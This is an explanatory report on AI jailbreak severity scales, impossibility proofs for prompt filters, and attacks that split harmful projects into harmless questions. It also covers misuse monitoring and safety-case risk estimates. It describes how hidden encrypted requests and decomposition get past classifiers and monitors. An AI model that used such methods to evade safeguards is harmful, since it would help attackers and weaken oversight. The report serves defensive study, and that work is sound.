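The parties to this dispute had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was, so Anthropic published a draft scale it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Poireault reports that Anthropic and its partners also want a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

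The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts |
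| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

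The four scores add up to a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level if the scoring seems to underestimate the danger, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on many servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because even an expert could not have got the same result elsewhere.

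If the technique had worked only on Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth. This would have lowered the total, even though a single flaw of this kind can do enormous damage. Anthropic can raise the level in such cases, and one of its listed reasons for doing so is a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak on the same model today. Every standard scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model behaves the same way in both cases, and the rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

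By the same reasoning, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to the suspension would also be CJS-0.

### Objections to the scale

A developer that scores a jailbreak of its own model has a conflict of interest, because a high score may lose it customers or even the right to sell the model. The rule against lowering a level gives some protection, but not where it matters most, because the developer still chooses the four scores. It also decides which tools to compare the model with and which tasks to test, and the assessment ends if either choice brings the capability gain to zero.

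Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) raises this problem and proposes handing the scale to a body with wider membership, such as the security organisation OWASP. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that system, and so also has a stake in the proposal.

CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency collect jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. This process would have addressed the main gap in the Fable 5 case, where each side relied on evidence that the other did not accept. But a government assessment would be more convincing if the agencies published their reasons, especially when critics suspect a political motive.

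A jailbreak's capability gain is measured against what attackers can already do with other models, and that baseline moves as companies release new ones. Suppose three companies release models that can all find a dangerous class of flaw, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. Each company can point to the other two and report no capability gain, although attackers are much better off than before. This comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to suspend one model, because attackers could switch to another, but it is a poor way to decide whether the whole industry's safeguards are adequate.

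Another scoring system treats overlap between companies in the opposite way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25·*V* + 0.15·*M* + 0.3·*R* + 0.3·*D*)

*V* is the share of tested companies whose models the technique affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *R* is how well it adapts to different subjects and *D* is how dangerous the answers are. A technique that scores 0.5 for both adaptability and danger gets 7.0 overall if it works on every model from five companies, but 3.65 if it works on only one of ten models, from one of the five companies. 0DIN's score rises when a technique breaks many models, whereas a CJS score falls when other models already provide the same help. 0DIN's score is therefore more useful for deciding which techniques the industry should defend against, and CJS for judging how much one developer's failure adds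 to the danger.

Neither score accounts for what a jailbroken model can do in a particular setting. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It also warns against using any severity score alone to decide what to repair first. Security teams did this for years with CVSS. Research cited in the article found that this worked no better than choosing flaws at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS.

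CNAS's own proposal has four axes that mostly resemble Anthropic's, but one, "depth", is new. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single message, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This would capture part of what Resilient Cyber finds missing, since an attacker gains much more from a model that stays jailbroken through a whole operation than from one that gives a single answer.

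The work has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum had proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely matches Anthropic's draft. A shared scale would make ratings easier to compare and stop each company inventing its own. The conflict of interest would remain, because the Forum's members make the models it would rate.

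### Claims that outsiders can't check

A severity scale is useful only when someone can examine the jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's release, the well-known jailbreaker "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have broken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. In its 12 June statement, the company described the potential jailbreaks it had seen so far as harmless answers or minor findings that offered nothing specific to Mythos.

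Pliny later claimed to have a universal jailbreak and to be withholding it. Outsiders can't confirm or refute this while the method stays private. CNAS notes that Fable 5's model card describes a jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute developed within hours for single messages and extended to longer agentic tasks within days, so Pliny's claim is not implausible. But a jailbreaker gains attention from such a claim whether or not it is true, and Pliny's earlier claim was disputed.

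On the CJS scale, a working universal jailbreak would score high for breadth but low for discoverability while it stayed secret. The discoverability score could rise quickly if Pliny published the method or someone else found it. Anthropic is better placed than outsiders to investigate, because anyone who tested such a method on Fable 5 would have left a record in Anthropic's logs. The company would have to recognise the attack within 30 days, before the record expired.

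## Can a filter ever be complete, and how strong is strong enough?

Developers fix jailbreaks one at a time, and two arguments suggest that they can never finish. One is a mathematical proof about filters weaker than the model they protect. The other is that an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless questions. If no filter can be complete, developers have to decide how much protection is enough.

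### A proof that some prompts defeat every fast filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that are much faster than the language model they protect. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, there could be a model and a second source of prompts that draw harmful answers from it, and no such filter could tell the two sources apart.

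The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. In the best-known version, from 1996, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers to get *n*, and the solver has to find the remainder when this number is divided by *n*:

*r*^(2^*t*)

Without the primes, the solver has to start from *r* and square *t* times in a row. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring uses the previous result. The setter can use the primes to shorten the exponent. For example, if *n* is 77 (7 × 11), *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach the answer, 16. The setter divides the exponent, 1,024, by 60 (6 × 10), keeps the remainder, 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large *t*, the setter still finishes almost at once, while the solver may need hours.

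In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, which makes it look like random digits. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker can substitute those digits while an ordinary model writes an innocent question about, say, gardening. The protected model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the question from an ordinary one.

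Ball and colleagues also prove three related results. In the table, "any practical filter" means any filter that runs in polynomial time, so its running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text.

| What the filter checks | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts (main result) | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any much faster than the model | Find and solve the hidden puzzle |
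| Prompts | One-way functions exist | Any practical filter | Share a secret key with the attacker |
| Prompts | Public-key encryption exists | Any practical filter | Hold the secret half of a published key |
| Prompts and answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Any practical filter, even one slower than the model | Write answers whose harm is hidden |

The main result's assumption about speed is realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would be expensive, and the developer would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Anthropic's production classifiers add only about 1% to the compute of the model they protect.

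### From the proof to real systems

The theorem shows that a vulnerable model can exist, but it doesn't show that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is one. An attacker can't choose how a hosted model works, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for searching gardening questions for encrypted instructions. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived. They reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical. Such cases are a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but they don't show how hard it is to beat the filters in use.

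A milder form of the problem already occurs without cryptography when the protected model can decode a cipher or process a rare language that the filter can't.

Classifiers that read the answer have an advantage over the prompt filters in the main theorem, because the model in that construction decrypts the request and then answers it in plain words, which an exchange classifier could recognise. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the hidden request could also tell the model to disguise its answer. The result for filters that see both the prompt and the answer is less relevant to jailbreaks. It concerns answers whose harm only emerges in the world, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients, whereas someone who wants instructions for a weapon has to be able to read them.

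The theorem doesn't apply to activation probes, because it covers only filters that can't see inside the model. The model has to decrypt the hidden request to obey it, and a probe could in principle detect the decrypted request without solving the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model. But the theorem doesn't show that a probe would succeed, and the probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked none of the optimised prompts.

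A developer could also paraphrase every prompt, which might scramble the hidden digits. Ball and colleagues show that this defense fails if the attacker can hide a message that survives paraphrasing. They link the problem to watermarking, which hides a mark in text to identify the model that wrote it. Researchers don't yet have fully provable watermarks that survive editing, so this part of the argument is conditional.

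### Harmful projects made of harmless questions

Dividing a harmful project into harmless questions is a more practical threat because it works on existing models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not directly asked how to build a bomb.

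To measure how much this approach helps an attacker, the researchers needed questions that guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer. They generated 4,800 candidates from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. They kept a question only if several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer, Claude Sonnet refused it, and two weaker open-weight models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 biology questions met all three conditions.

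The simulated attacker had a weak model without safeguards and could send up to twelve messages per question to a strong, guarded model. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly using the more effective of two ways of dividing the questions.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Divided into harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
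| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Dividing requests worked about as well as the best jailbreak on the two Claude models and much better on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. Stronger defences against jailbreaks may therefore lead attackers to divide their requests instead.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5 overstates what the attacker gained. Brown and colleagues define uplift as

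uplift = success with the guarded model − success with the weak model alone

The weak model scored close to random guessing, which would be about 25% on four-option questions. GPT-5's uplift is then roughly 26 percentage points, not 49. The test also consists of isolated multiple-choice questions, whereas in a real project the attacker has to do laboratory work and diagnose mistakes.

### Monitoring the whole project

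A filter that reads one message at a time cannot catch a harmful request split into smaller questions, because the harm lies in combining the answers. The usual response is to monitor everything a user asks. Splitting a request leaves a record of refusals, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions. An account with repeated refusals on related subjects is more suspicious than any one of its messages.

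In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some transcripts, a user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished these transcripts well from harmless ones (AUROC 0.95).

The monitors were much worse at recognising when the harm began. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt work that still looks innocent, and a flag at message 71 would come too late. Pramod and colleagues counted a detection as successful only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By this measure, every monitor did poorly on divided tasks.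 Late detection can still support an account ban, but it can't recover stolen data.

The researchers also let monitors flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts, which would produce far too many false alarms in real traffic, where attacks are rare. Each transcript contained the whole project. A real attacker can start new conversations, open more accounts or ask another company's model some of the questions, and then no developer has the complete record.

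### Turning hours of effort into a level of risk

Since some attacks will succeed, a developer needs another way to justify a release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give dangerous help. If the model can, the developer has to make the second kind of case, that the safeguards keep the risk low.

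*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* works through an argument of the second kind for novices, whom it defines as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer first argues that the model could add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. It then has to show that the safeguards and its plans for repairing them keep that risk below a set threshold, and that they will stay in place.

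The main evidence comes from red-teamers, who try to get a representative set of harmful requests answered. The developer records how many hours each person needs to get a given number of requests answered. Red-teamers may use any method, including splitting a request into harmless questions, so the result doesn't depend on the filter being complete. A separate test estimates how many hours account bans would add.

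The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* hours, and *f*(*t*) describes how many hours people are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk with and without the model, and the difference is the risk the model adds. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because the attacker spends some of the *t* hours getting past them.

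In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year start a project with 40 steps. Each step takes 25 hours without AI, or 5 hours with one answer from an unguarded model. The share of people willing to work for at least *t* hours is e^(−*t*/200), so people are willing to work 200 hours on average. One in ten of those who finish succeeds.

| Extra hours to get each answer | Hours for the project | People who finish | Expected successes per year | Successes added by the model |
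|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no safeguards) | 200 | 36.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 400 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 600 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0 |

In this example, the safeguards would be strong enough if getting past them took 20 extra hours per answer, because that is as much time as the answer saves, and the model would no longer help.

In the table, the attacker has to defeat the safeguards again for every answer. A universal jailbreak that takes 20 hours to find and then works on all 40 requests adds only 20 hours to the project, so the expected number of successes falls from 3.7 to 3.3. If the developer repairs each jailbreak after five requests, the attacker needs eight of them. The project then takes 360 hours, and the expected number of successes falls to 1.7. Fast repairs can therefore matter more than how hard the first jailbreak is to find.

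The example safety case gives the developer a month to respond to rising risk. In one simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed that long to make use of it. This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, as many cyberattacks do. The paper leaves fast-moving threats as an open problem.

The estimates also depend on facts that are very hard to learn, such as how long would-be attackers persist. If they are willing to spend 400 hours on average instead of 200, safeguards that add 10 hours per answer allow 2.2 successes a year instead of 0.5. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calls its calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It recommends cautious estimates, but warns that excessive caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.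 Even if the estimates are poor, developers who use the method must state their assumptions, which outsiders can then dispute.

### What official guidance asks for

The example safety case follows five steps from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states which attackers and harms the safeguards have to stop, describes the safeguards, tests them, keeps testing them after release, and argues that the evidence is sufficient. The steps don't specify how much risk is acceptable, so the developer still has to decide that.

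The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further by tying the release decision to that argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for the most advanced models, which its drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign it accept several duties that bear on jailbreaks:

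- Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter names jailbreaking as an example of such pressure.
- The company has to leave a safety margin for the possibility that people get round its safeguards.
- It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, and has to give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification.
- The justification has to include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

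That last duty is especially useful for safeguards. For example, a developer could write that its argument fails if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than a week, and regulators would then know what to watch for. The chapter also says that a company normally can't delay an independent evaluator's publication of findings by more than 30 business days, though it allows a longer delay if publishing would materially increase the risk.

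The chapter doesn't define "sufficiently robust". A fixed number would soon be out of date, but without one, two companies can judge equally strong safeguards differently. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard is more concrete, but it leaves out attackers who adapt.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back new models

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, and that the pause had delayed some launches.

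In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. The delay is separate from the release pause, so its length is no guide to how long the pause will last.

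Safeguards that are strong enough for one model can be too weak for the next. Suppose the safeguards in the earlier example still add 10 hours per answer, but a new model cuts the work on each step from 5 hours to 2. The safeguards are as hard to get past as before, but the whole project takes 480 hours instead of 600. The expected number of successes rises from 0.5 to 0.9 a year.

Amodei's explanation, as quoted, gives no measure of the required standard, so outsiders can't check whether the classifiers have reached it when releases resume. The decision is still a costly signal, because Anthropic gave up sales to make it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

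### When the attacker can use another model

An attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards may be able to download an open-weight model instead. Brown and colleagues used a simple jailbreak to ask models the chemical, biological and cybercrime questions in HarmBench, an older benchmark. Most of the models scored above 80%, including relatively weak ones. A hosted model that refuses those questions prevents little harm, because the answers are available elsewhere.

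Suppose an open-weight model in the earlier example cuts each step to 10 hours. Attackers can then finish the project in 400 hours without any hosted model, and 1.4 of them succeed each year. A stronger hosted model would allow another 2.3 successes if it were unguarded, and safeguards can still prevent those. But once the safeguards add 5 hours per answer, attackers do just as well with the open-weight model, so stronger safeguards prevent no further successes.

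The hosted model's developer could then truthfully report that the model adds no risk, even though attackers would succeed about 20 times as often as in a world without AI. Severity ratings based on capability gain have the same weakness.

Even an open-weight model that is far behind the best hosted models can also help an attacker get around their safeguards. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the weak model couldn't answer the hard questions, but it could divide them into harmless ones for the guarded model and combine the replies.

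The EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* partly accounts for substitution. It exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if people can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little. It has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse. That is sensible, because a hosted model may be easier to use than a downloaded one, and its developer can ban users and report them to the police.

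If attackers can get the help elsewhere, other defences have to make that help less useful. The example safety case mentions hardening critical infrastructure and using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. In the invented example, halving the chance of success for people who finish the project would halve the expected number of successes, whichever model they used.
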